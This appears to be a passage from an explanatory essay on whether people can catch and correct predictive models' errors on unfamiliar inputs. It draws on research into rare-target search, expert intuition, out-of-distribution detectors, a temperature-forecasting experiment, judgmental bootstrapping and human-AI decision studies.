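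Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of this effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for hazards. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of work by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, reports that specialists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of images when they saw the images during ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

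People do worse with things that hardly ever appear. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs used data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs point out that some signs of disease can be just as rare. One sign of breast cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, although about 0.5% of the women screened have cancer.

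People probably get little experience with any one kind of unfamiliar input, because inputs can be unfamiliar in many ways. If 1% of a hospital's scans are strange, and these are split evenly among fifty kinds, each kind appears about once in 5,000 scans. A radiologist who saw one strange scan a week would see each kind about once a year.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to train away. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce it, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. This helped them find more of the rare targets later, but also led to more false alarms. A hospital could copy this by mixing known odd scans in with the real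 ones, but it could only include the kinds of oddity that somebody had already thought of.

The main reason for caution in applying this research to unfamiliar inputs is that the people in these experiments knew what they were looking for. Someone watching for a case unlike the training data has no description of it, which should make the task harder unless the oddity is obvious.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

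Experts can miss even obvious things when they are looking for something else. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes perhaps the best-known demonstration in radiology. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. They had put a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a nodule, in one set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it.

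Experience may make people less likely to notice an unusual input. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked people to compare that print with another. Professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss the gorilla when it was large.

Experts learn what is irrelevant from familiar cases, so in an unfamiliar case they may ignore an important detail. Missing a gorilla is arguably harmless, because a gorilla has nothing to do with lung cancer or matching fingerprints. Robson and Tangen take roughly this view, and see the result as a sign that experts have learned to filter out irrelevant information. They may well be right about ordinary prints. However, some of the radiology experiments in the review also used unexpected findings that mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass.

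A slight change to every image is harder to notice than a gorilla, which is a separate object in an otherwise normal picture. If a clinic buys a new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter, there is no object to find, and the new images will look normal to the staff after a few days.

### Can anyone have practice with the unfamiliar?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their differences over intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition was excellent. They agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

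Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet these conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, using signs they could not at first describe. People who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't meet them, because the future is too unpredictable for reliable cues to exist.

Nobody has practised on a case that is new in every respect. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structure has lost some of its heat shielding. The fire follows physical laws, so there may be reliable cues, but the firefighters have had no chance to learn them.

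Kahneman and Klein count recognising that a case is new as a mark of real expertise. They mention doctors who realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Doctors can develop this kind of skill through practice on ordinary cases, because it depends on knowing what ordinary patients look like. This is a good reason to think that experts can notice unfamiliar cases, but noticing one doesn't help them decide what to predict instead.

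Kahneman and Klein say that people are poor at telling their correct intuitions from their faulty ones. An expert may feel equally sure of both, so confidence is a bad guide to accuracy. A doctor's sense that a patient is unusual may deserve attention even when the doctor's confident guess about the diagnosis does not.

A radiologist gets practice with patients, but to learn where a model fails she also needs feedback on its failures. If she reads 50 scans a day, and one in every 500 is an unfamiliar scan that the model gets wrong, she sees such a failure about once every ten working days. If another department makes the correct diagnosis months later, she may never connect it with the scan.

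Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, and so gave them the disease. Overrides can create a milder version of this problem. A loan officer who rejects an applicant the model would have accepted never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so she can't tell whether her override was right.

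Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise algorithms, partly to watch for changes in the environment. They acknowledge that this is difficult because people tend to become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

### When people and models find different things strange

A case that is strange to a person may be routine for the model, as with the dermatologist's rare disease. Research on degraded images shows how much the cases people find strange can differ from those that are unlike the model's training data.

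People used to be clearly better than neural networks at recognising objects in distorted images. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, compared people with three well-known networks on photographs degraded in twelve ways, such as adding noise or reducing the contrast. People did better under nearly all of these conditions. By 2021 the gap had largely closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos's group found that the best models beat people on most of its tests with distorted or unusual images, though people saw each image only briefly. People and models still made mistakes on different images.

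In the 2018 experiments, networks trained on images with one kind of distortion did better than people on that kind. But a network trained on "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random dots black or white, did no better than chance on images with another kind of noise, which makes each dot slightly lighter or darker at random. To a person, both look much like static on an old television, so someone watching over that network would probably have worried equally about both kinds of image, or about neither, even though the network failed on only one.

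In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) gave unfamiliar data to three existing health models. One of them, which sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven types, classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Anyone looking at the photographs would have seen the mistake.

Another model detects crackles and wheezes in recordings of breathing. It was right 78.5% of the time on recordings like those it was trained on, but only 2.1% of the time on a collection made with a particular electronic stethoscope. Random guessing among its four possible answers would probably have done better, so the two collections may also differ in how they label sounds. Still, the new recordings contained the same kinds of sound as the old ones, so a nurse listening to them would have heard ordinary crackles, wheezes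 and normal breathing, and would have had little reason to distrust the model.

### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

Software with access to the training data might detect unfamiliar inputs better than a person can. Such a program, called an *out-of-distribution detector*, scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

One method that Park and colleagues tested looks at the activity inside a neural network. Each type of training example, such as wheezes, produces a typical pattern of activity. The detector measures how far the activity for a new input, *f*, is from the average for the nearest type, μ, and allows for how much the activity normally varies, Σ:

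distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single number rather than a whole pattern, the *Mahalanobis distance* is the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance. If wheezes give an average value of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away, so its distance is 9. A second method, based on *Gram matrices*, checks whether parts of the network are active together as they were for the training examples.

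The table shows how often each method flagged unfamiliar inputs when the threshold let through 95% of familiar ones. The accuracy in brackets was measured on familiar data.

| Unfamiliar input | Model's accuracy | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, to the skin model | does not apply | 100% | 95% |
| Skin lesions from another collection | 74% (92%) | 10% | 26% |
| General sounds from YouTube, to the lung model | does not apply | 98% | 97% |
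| Lung sounds from another stethoscope | 2% (79%) | 46% | 42% |
| Healthy people acting out Parkinson's movements | 27% (82%) | 98% | 99% |

The detectors were excellent at catching faces, but a person would have noticed those without help. They did much worse on the other skin and lung collections, where a person would need help. With the Mahalanobis method, at least 52% of the recordings from the other stethoscope were misclassified and not flagged. The movement data are an encouraging exception, since few people could tell real from acted tremor from a graph. A third method, which uses only the model's final outputs, caught none of the faces at this threshold, so those outputs can fail to reveal an absurd input.

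Even a good detector can produce more false flags than correct ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 98% of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. That makes 98 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about one flag in six is correct. If the detector catches only 46% of the unfamiliar inputs, about one flag in twelve is correct. The flags may still help a human checker, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and unfamiliar inputs are more common among the flagged inputs than the 1 in 100 overall.

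Park and colleagues also tested how 192 members of the public respond to such a score. Participants saw simulated results from the three health models, with and without a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for how familiar the input was. People trusted results with a high score more and results with a low score less. Their willingness to make a medical decision changed in the same way, but by less. They also learned to some extent which inputs would score highly. When they picked these from five examples, the overlap with the correct choices was 0.75 for images and 0.64 for movement data, where 1 is a perfect match.

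The decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers didn't measure whether the score improved them. The name "confidence score" could also mislead people, because the model can be wrong about a familiar input, and the detector can mistake an unfamiliar input for a familiar one. The researchers scaled the score so that any input below the threshold gets at least 90. With the Mahalanobis method, about nine in ten pictures from the other skin collection would therefore have scored 90 or more. The model was wrong on a quarter of that collection, so people who trust high scores would have trusted most of its mistakes there.

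Software can also help people understand why inputs are unfamiliar. In *DEEPLENS*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a tool for developers of language software. It flags a text when the model gives no answer a high probability, then groups similar flagged texts and highlights their important words. Twenty-four programmers used both the full tool and a version without the groups and highlights. They found an average of 3.54 types of unfamiliar text with the full tool and 1.25 with the other version. Both versions flagged unfamiliar texts, so the improvement came from helping people see what the flagged texts had in common.

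The programmers could look through a whole collection of texts, whereas a doctor or loan officer usually sees one case at a time. This matters when each case looks normal by itself. Song and colleagues mention Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's online searches. In 2013 it missed the peak of the flu season by 140%, partly because people had changed how they searched. A person reading the searches one by one would probably have noticed nothing odd.

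## Can people adapt a model's temperature forecasts to an unfamiliar city?

Noticing that a case is unfamiliar helps only if the person can then improve the prediction. Hardy and colleagues tested this second step almost in isolation by asking Americans to forecast temperatures in cities around the world and letting some of them consult a model built only on American cities. Participants were given each city's name, so they could easily tell which cities were outside the United States, whereas a doctor whose clinic has bought a new scanner isn't told that its images are unfamiliar to the model.

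### How the experiment worked

The 1,440 participants were members of the public recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person forecast the average high temperature in every month for three cities: one in the United States, such as Denver; one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, such as Cairo; and one in the southern hemisphere, such as Lima. The researchers chose from eight cities of each kind and checked the forecasts against weather-station records from 1980 to 2020. Participants never learned how accurate their forecasts were.

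About half of the participants made their forecasts without help. For each city, the others first chose one of the 18 largest American metropolitan areas, and the screen showed them a smooth curve fitted to that area's actual monthly highs while they entered their own figures. They might pick Philadelphia for Baltimore and change almost nothing, or pick Phoenix for Cairo and lower the summer months.

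The task took less than 12 minutes on average and paid $1.50. It began with a practice round on Berlin, and the researchers replaced 196 people who gave nonsensical answers in it, such as a January no colder than July. Everyone who remained had therefore shown that they knew how the seasons run in the northern hemisphere, but not that they knew the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

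### Kind and wicked environments

Hardy and colleagues call the American cities a *kind* environment, the other northern cities *challenging* and the southern cities *wicked*. The terms *kind* and *wicked* come from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who in 2001 called a learning environment wicked if its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example was a doctor who infected patients with the typhoid he predicted they would develop.

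*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the terms more broadly. It distinguishes the setting where a person learns something from the setting where the person uses it. An environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random differences, and wicked if they differ systematically. Suppose a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. She learns how well high scorers do the job, but has no experience with low scorers if she later has to predict how one would do. Hogarth and colleagues add that people often assume by default that the settings match, partly because it is hard to know how to correct for what is missing.

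The terms have this second sense in the temperature experiment. Participants got no feedback in any environment, so the American cities were kind only because American temperatures are a good guide to them. They were also the cities that American participants probably knew best. As the cities became less like the model's, participants also knew less about them, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

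### People did better with the model

The table gives the average error in degrees Fahrenheit, ignoring whether a forecast was too high or too low. (A difference of 9 degrees Fahrenheit is 5 degrees Celsius.)

| Cities | Without the model | With the model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 14.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Other northern | 15.9 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| Southern | 17.9 | 15.9 | 2.0 |
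| All | 16.1 | 12.7 | 3.4 |

The model reduced the average error for all 24 cities. As the cities became less like American ones, the reduction shrank from a third of the unaided error to about a ninth. The researchers predicted the improvements for the first two groups of cities before collecting the data, but they added the test for the southern cities afterwards.

This is good evidence that an old model can help people in a new place. It isn't enough to show complementarity, which also requires people with the model to beat the model itself. The unaided participants were also easy to beat. They were off by 14.5 degrees on cities in their own country, while typing 70 into all twelve boxes for Sydney would have been off by only about 5.5 degrees on average. Even with the model, participants were off by 15.9 degrees across the southern cities, several of which are about as mild as Sydney.

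Preliminary results also suggest that the model helped people who knew little about weather more than it helped people who knew a lot. One would expect this if much of the benefit came from replacing bad guesses with real temperatures.

### Choosing a city and adjusting its figures

People with the model contributed by choosing an American city and changing the model's figures. Hardy and colleagues examined these two contributions separately, in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

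The most popular choice was the American city with temperatures closest to the target's for five of the eight American targets, two of the eight other northern targets and one of the eight southern targets. The southern count may understate how well participants chose, because a person who plans to reverse the seasons may sensibly choose a city whose unreversed temperatures are far from the target's.

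To judge the adjustments, the researchers calculated how large the error would have been if each person had simply copied the chosen city's curve.

| Cities | Effect of adjustments, all participants | Effect of adjustments, top 10% in climate knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| American | Less accurate | Slightly less accurate |
| Other northern | Between the other two results | Little effect |
| Southern | Little effect | Much more accurate |

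For American cities, people would have made better forecasts by choosing a city and leaving its curve unchanged. The curve was already close, and an adjustment makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as the error it is meant to correct. When the error is a degree or two, almost any change people bother to make is too large. These adjustments were false alarms, and the most knowledgeable people made them too. Hardy and colleagues suggest making it easier to submit the old model's figures unchanged, or discouraging small adjustments.

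The southern result for all participants combines very different individual results. If the top 10% made the forecasts much better and the overall effect was close to zero, the other 90% must have made them slightly worse on average.

The researchers identified the top 10% from the weather quiz at the end, using a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. About 70 of these people would have had the model, and each forecast one southern city, so the result is based on roughly nine forecasters per city. It also comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Still, it is the experiment's best evidence that people can correct a model on unfamiliar cases, because these people removed much of a large, systematic error. It also fits Armstrong and Collopy's review, *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, which found that combining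 judgement with statistical methods generally improves accuracy when the experts know the subject.

When a firm starts using an old model on a new population, it has no results to show which of its staff forecast well there. It could give them a similar quiz on the first day and let only the high scorers adjust the model. The temperature experiment suggests this might work, at least where the relevant knowledge is easy to test.

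These "experts" were the members of the public who scored highest on a ten-question quiz. Professional forecasters know far more and get daily feedback, so these findings may not apply to them.

### Turning Miami into Sydney

Sydney shows why partial knowledge helped most people so little. Miami's hottest months are July and August, when Sydney is near its coldest. The table uses recent long-term averages for the two cities, rounded to the nearest degree Fahrenheit. The third column shifts Miami's figures by six months, so Miami's July average becomes Sydney's January forecast. The fourth column also lowers the shifted figures by 11 degrees.

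| Month | Miami | Miami, moved six months | Moved and lowered by 11 | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 76 | 91 | 80 | 81 |
| February | 78 | 91 | 80 | 80 |
| March | 81 | 89 | 78 | 78 |
| April | 84 | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| May | 87 | 81 | 70 | 70 |
| June | 89 | 78 | 67 | 65 |
| July | 91 | 76 | 65 | 64 |
| August | 91 | 78 | 67 | 67 |
| September | 89 | 81 | 70 | 71 |
| October | 86 | 84 | 73 | 74 |
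| November | 81 | 87 | 76 | 76 |
| December | 78 | 89 | 78 | 78 |
| Average error | 12.3 | 11.1 | 0.6 | |

Copying Miami's figures gives an average error of 12.3 degrees. The figures are almost right from December to March but 27 degrees too high in July. A person who only corrects for the reversed seasons cuts the average error by just one degree or so, because the seasonal pattern is right but the forecast for every month is still 10 to 13 degrees too high.

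Someone who knows that Sydney is cooler than Miami but forgets that their seasons are reversed doesn't do much better. Lowering the original figures by 11 gives an average error of 9.3. Correcting for the seasons as well reduces the error to 0.6, which is about as accurate as a forecast in whole degrees can be.

So a participant could know the most important fact about southern weather, that the seasons are reversed, and apply it correctly, yet barely improve the forecasts. The fact still matters because once the seasons are corrected, each further degree a participant subtracts from the forecasts reduces the error by a degree until they are about right, so even a cautious second correction helps.

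Hardy and colleagues mention another way to use Miami, which is to flip its curve around the January value. January stays at 76 degrees, while July, which is 15 degrees warmer than January in Miami, becomes 15 degrees cooler. That puts July at 61, against Sydney's actual 64, and the average error over the year is 5.4 degrees. Flipping the curve both reverses the seasons and lowers the temperatures, so a person gets much of the benefit without having to know how much cooler Sydney is.

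A programmer could also easily build the reversal into the American model by adding a line that moves the figures by six months for any city south of the equator. People would then not need to correct the model's forecasts for the reversed seasons. They are most useful here for supplying the rule, which they have to do only once. Hardy and colleagues did not compare participants with a model that had such a rule, so the experiment does not show whether the best forecasters knew anything else that would be harder to write down.

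### Judgmental bootstrapping

The second half of the method is judgmental bootstrapping, in which a model fitted to the expert's estimates replaces the expert. The model is usually a weighted sum:

estimate = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The *x* values are facts about a case, such as the size of a shop and the number of people who walk past it. In ordinary statistical prediction, the statistician chooses the weights *b* to fit past outcomes, whereas in judgmental bootstrapping they are chosen to fit the expert's estimates, so no outcomes are needed.

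Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, traces the idea to a 1917 study in which corn experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A formula fitted to the ratings matched the experts closely but had little relation to the actual yield. It also revealed that the experts predicted poorly because they gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, wrote about the study in 1923.

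In *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, Yntema and Torgerson (1961) imagined a person telling a computer how to make decisions and then leaving it to make them. According to Armstrong, six people in their experiment learned to judge the "worth" of 180 ellipses from their size, shape and colour. After 11 days of practice with feedback, the people's judgements had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values. Simple formulas fitted to those judgements reached 0.89.

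A model fitted to a person's estimates can be more accurate than the person. The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. A manager may estimate sales of 90 for a shop on Monday and 110 for an identical shop on Friday, because she is in a better mood. A model fitted to her estimates gives both shops the same number, probably near 100.

The copy also loses something. Psychologists describe both effects with the *lens model equation*, which Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use in their review of the evidence:

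rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₛ²) √(1 − Rₑ²)

Here rₐ is the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of those facts reproduces the person's judgements. G measures how closely the two sums agree. C is the correlation between the first sum's errors in predicting the outcomes and the second's errors in reproducing the judgements, so it is positive if the person knows something useful that the sums miss.

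The bootstrapped model's correlation with outcomes is G Rₑ. Removing the factor Rₛ, which is less than 1 for anyone who is inconsistent, improves the correlation, but the model also loses the entire second term.

Suppose that G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.7 and Rₛ is 0.8, so the model's correlation with outcomes is 0.56. If C is 0.1, the person's correlation is 0.49, so replacing the person with the model improves the predictions. If C is 0.4, the person's correlation is 0.62, so the replacement makes the predictions worse.

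This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an expert to handle the exceptions. Ann noticed damp when she valued houses. A model fitted to her valuations using only the size of each house would treat size consistently but would not account for damp. Armstrong accepts that a bootstrapped model should do badly on broken-leg cases, but adds that no researcher had found the problem to be serious. Studies made up mostly of ordinary cases would be unlikely to find it.

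### How much does bootstrapping usually help?

Armstrong found 11 comparisons between experts and models of those experts. The models were more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. Kaufmann and Wittmann looked at 52 tasks and found that the model did better in 42. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though they found no clear evidence that expertise caused the difference. In five weather tasks the gain was practically zero. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, also expected the improvement to be slight.

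Dawes compared these models with even cruder ones. When students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, and models of their predictions reached 0.50. But models that gave each fact a random weight in the right direction reached 0.51, and models that weighted the facts equally reached 0.60.

The students had therefore contributed little beyond knowing whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. If that holds for a new population, the ice-cream franchise might not need its expert to estimate sales for dozens of foreign sites. It could instead ask the expert which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower the estimate, and then weight them equally.

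### Bootstrapping the temperature forecasts

Hardy and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the only input was the month. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 forecasts for each city, 4,320 curves in all, and replaced the forecasts with the curve's values. This reduced the average error by 0.75 degrees for people without the American model and by 0.63 degrees for people with it.

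For people with the model, subtracting its benefit from the benefit of the whole method shows where the curves helped.

| Cities | Reduction from the American model | Further reduction from the curve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 4.8 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| Other northern | 3.4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Southern | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The curves helped most where the American model helped least. Hardy and colleagues find this their most intriguing result because it makes the whole method steadier across easy and hard tasks. They suggest the method could suit forecasters who don't know how hard their task is, if other experiments show the same pattern.

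The experiment did not test why the pattern occurred, but at least two reasons are plausible. People probably guess more erratically about places they don't know. If someone enters 70, 84 and 74 for three successive months, fitting a smooth curve pulls the 84 down towards its neighbours. For American cities, people could also follow a curve that was already smooth and roughly right, so there was less to correct.

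The other possible reason, which reflects less well on the method, is that smoothing also tends to flatten a curve, bringing summer and winter closer together. This reduces the error for anyone who has the seasons backwards. The researchers' procedure also favoured flatter curves when several fitted about equally well.

Hardy and colleagues also tried an even simpler method, which replaces each month's forecast with the average of the months on either side, and found that it had similar benefits. A person who lowers Miami's figures by 11 degrees but forgets to reverse the seasons has an average error of 9.3 degrees for Sydney. This person's forecasts are not erratic, but the method still reduces their error to 8.6 degrees. It also introduces an error of 0.8 degrees into a perfect set of forecasts for Sydney.

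If flattening explains much of the southern gain, the gain depends on people having overestimated the differences between cases. It might not appear in a task where people tend to underestimate those differences, because flattening would then make their estimates worse. The older studies don't show whether this is true, because most of them measured success by correlation, which doesn't change if every estimate moves closer to the average by the same proportion.

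The curves also did less than the full method is meant to do. Each covered the same city and 12 months that the person had already forecast. None predicted temperatures in another southern city, which would have been closer to what the franchise needs after its expert has estimated sales for the first few shops abroad.

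## Do people with a model's help do better on unfamiliar cases in other experiments?

In the temperature experiment, no model could forecast Sydney directly, so participants had to adapt figures for an American city. More often, a model predicts the unfamiliar case itself, and a person has to decide whether to accept the prediction. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports three large experiments on that decision.

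Earlier studies had mostly found that people with a model's help do better than people alone but worse than the model alone. Liu and colleagues thought the tests were too favourable to the model. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, build the model from one part and test both the model and people on the other, so the test cases resemble the training cases. On cases from a different population, the model should do worse and people should have a better chance of catching its mistakes.

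### Young defendants and short biographies

Two of the three tasks used records of American defendants. In the pretrial task, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the third task, they read a short online biography and said whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

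The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving part of each dataset out of the training data. They left out defendants under 25 in the pretrial task, defendants under 26 in the reoffending task, and biographies shorter than 281 characters.

Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group of 216 had no help. Three groups saw the model's prediction for every case, and two groups practised with the model and then predicted without it. The table gives the accuracy of people without help and of the model alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for defendants and 20% for professions.

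| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, every group with the model's help was less accurate than the model. On unfamiliar cases, every group was still less accurate at predicting professions, but people were about as accurate as the model in the defendant tasks. A few groups had a slight lead over the model in the defendant tasks, but none of these leads was statistically significant. People who had practised with the model and then predicted without it had the largest lead in the pretrial task and the only lead in the reoffending task.

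Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate at identifying professions in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, though for one of the three groups the gain over people without help was not significant on unfamiliar cases. Seeing the predictions made no detectable difference in either defendant task.

The design gave people a good chance to beat the models, because the researchers used simple models and chose the age and length limits that lowered their accuracy most. On young pretrial defendants, the model did little better than chance, and people with its help still couldn't reliably beat it. However, the participants were not judges, and the seven facts they saw may be almost no help in predicting the outcome.

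### A narrower gap can mean a worse model

Liu and colleagues found that the gap between people and the model was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases. They point out that the gap could shrink because the model got worse, even if people did nothing differently. The accuracy figures for people without help show how many percentage points each side changed from familiar to unfamiliar cases.

| Task | Change for people | Change for model | Model's lead shrinks by |
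|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | −5.0 | −13.4 | 8.4 |
| Reoffending | −5.5 | −9.4 | 3.9 |
| Professions | +4.9 | −7.5 | 12.4 |

In the defendant tasks, both people and the model were less accurate on unfamiliar cases, and the gap between them narrowed only because the model's accuracy fell more. In the professions task, people without help were more accurate on unfamiliar cases, but the model's decline still accounts for more than half of the change in the gap. No group that had help in any task was significantly more accurate on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. A hospital that tracks only the gap between its doctors' accuracy and its software's could therefore conclude that the doctors had improved when in fact the software had got worse.

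### Did people see when the model was wrong?

The researchers also counted how often people gave the same answer as the model. In the pretrial task, every group agreed with the model's wrong answers less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Some groups in the reoffending task did too. In the professions task, nearly every group agreed with wrong answers about as often on both kinds of case.

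Liu and colleagues take the defendant results as a sign that people recognise some of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But in the pretrial task, people who never saw the model or its predictions also agreed with it less often on young defendants, and they can't have been reacting to it. Of the three groups that did see the predictions, only one in each defendant task agreed significantly more with correct predictions than with wrong ones on unfamiliar cases, and none did on familiar cases.

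People were much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones in the professions task. They agreed with its right answers about 20 percentage points more often than with its wrong ones, and the gap reached 40 points for some groups on unfamiliar cases. They were still less accurate than the model because they also rejected many right answers. Suppose a model is right about 84 people out of 100, and a reader accepts 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The reader keeps 63 right answers and rejects eight wrong ones. Even if the reader corrects all eight, the total is only 71.

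On the short, unfamiliar biographies, people came closer to the model's performance mainly because they rejected fewer of its correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer texts make people more confident in their own reading and so more willing to overrule the model.

### Letting people experiment with the model

Some participants could change the details of a case and see whether the model's prediction changed. They could move a slider to make a defendant older or add prior arrests, or delete words from a biography. Liu and colleagues call these *interactive explanations*, and compared them with fixed ones that only highlighted the important facts or words. The researchers hoped that people who could test the model would find its weaknesses.

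People with interactive explanations were no more accurate than people with fixed ones, and they accepted just as many of the model's wrong predictions. In both defendant tasks, however, people who could experiment while predicting were more likely to say the help was useful.

The controls may also have drawn attention to the wrong facts. In the pretrial task, people who had used the controls were more likely to name age as a major influence on their own predictions, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three facts most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex.

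People who see a model's workings can mistake a pattern in the data for an error, and "correct" it, if they don't think of a reason for it. In an earlier pilot with 15 students, one student asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release, and thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose.

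### Relying on the model more when a case is strange

People may also trust a model too much on unfamiliar cases. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied *covariate shift*, a change in the inputs like the one in the supermarket before Christmas. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, even though it was less accurate on them.

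Liu and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction when people predicted professions. They suggest that some of the short biographies gave people too little information, so people relied on the model. This makes sense, because cases that are unfamiliar to the model are often difficult for people too. In the defendant tasks, for example, people without help also did worse on young defendants. People who don't know what to predict have an obvious reason to follow the model, and may not consider whether it can predict these cases any better than they can.

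These are early results, and Liu's models were simple even by the standards of 2021. Later work has studied what might make people more selective. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a language model. Some participants first practised on eight reviews, looking for mistakes in the advice and in the words the system had highlighted to explain it. After each review, they learned whether the advice had been right.

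This practice made people rely on the system less, but it did not help them choose when to rely on it. The advice was wrong for four of the eight practice reviews, and the researchers suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. In the flat-price experiments, by contrast, a warning about one flat's odd layout helped people correct the model. Telling people that a model can be wrong may mostly make them doubt correct predictions, unless they also learn which predictions are likely to be wrong.

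DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues propose in *Warnings and Endorsements* that people vary their adjustments to a model's predictions too little between familiar and unfamiliar cases, much as the shopkeeper gives the model the same weight for every product. The same adjustment can be too small for an unfamiliar case and too large for a familiar one.

Another approach is to have people decide in advance which kinds of case the model should handle, instead of reviewing its predictions one by one. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* applies this to content moderation. Its authors expected people to find it harder to identify where a model is trustworthy on out-of-distribution cases, because the model is more likely to rely on accidental patterns there. So people using this approach still need to know where the model fails.

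### Does it matter who is better alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to improve on people's performance when people were better alone, but adding people tended to worsen AI's performance when AI was better alone. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a text.

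The pooled result gives some support to the idea that people can help on unfamiliar cases. If a model does worse than a person on such cases, the pair might gain there even though it loses elsewhere. But in Liu's pretrial task, the model went from 7.5 points ahead of people to 0.9 points behind, and the pair still made no reliable gain. The pooled result also compares different experiments, so it doesn't show that making a model worse at a given task would make people good partners for it.

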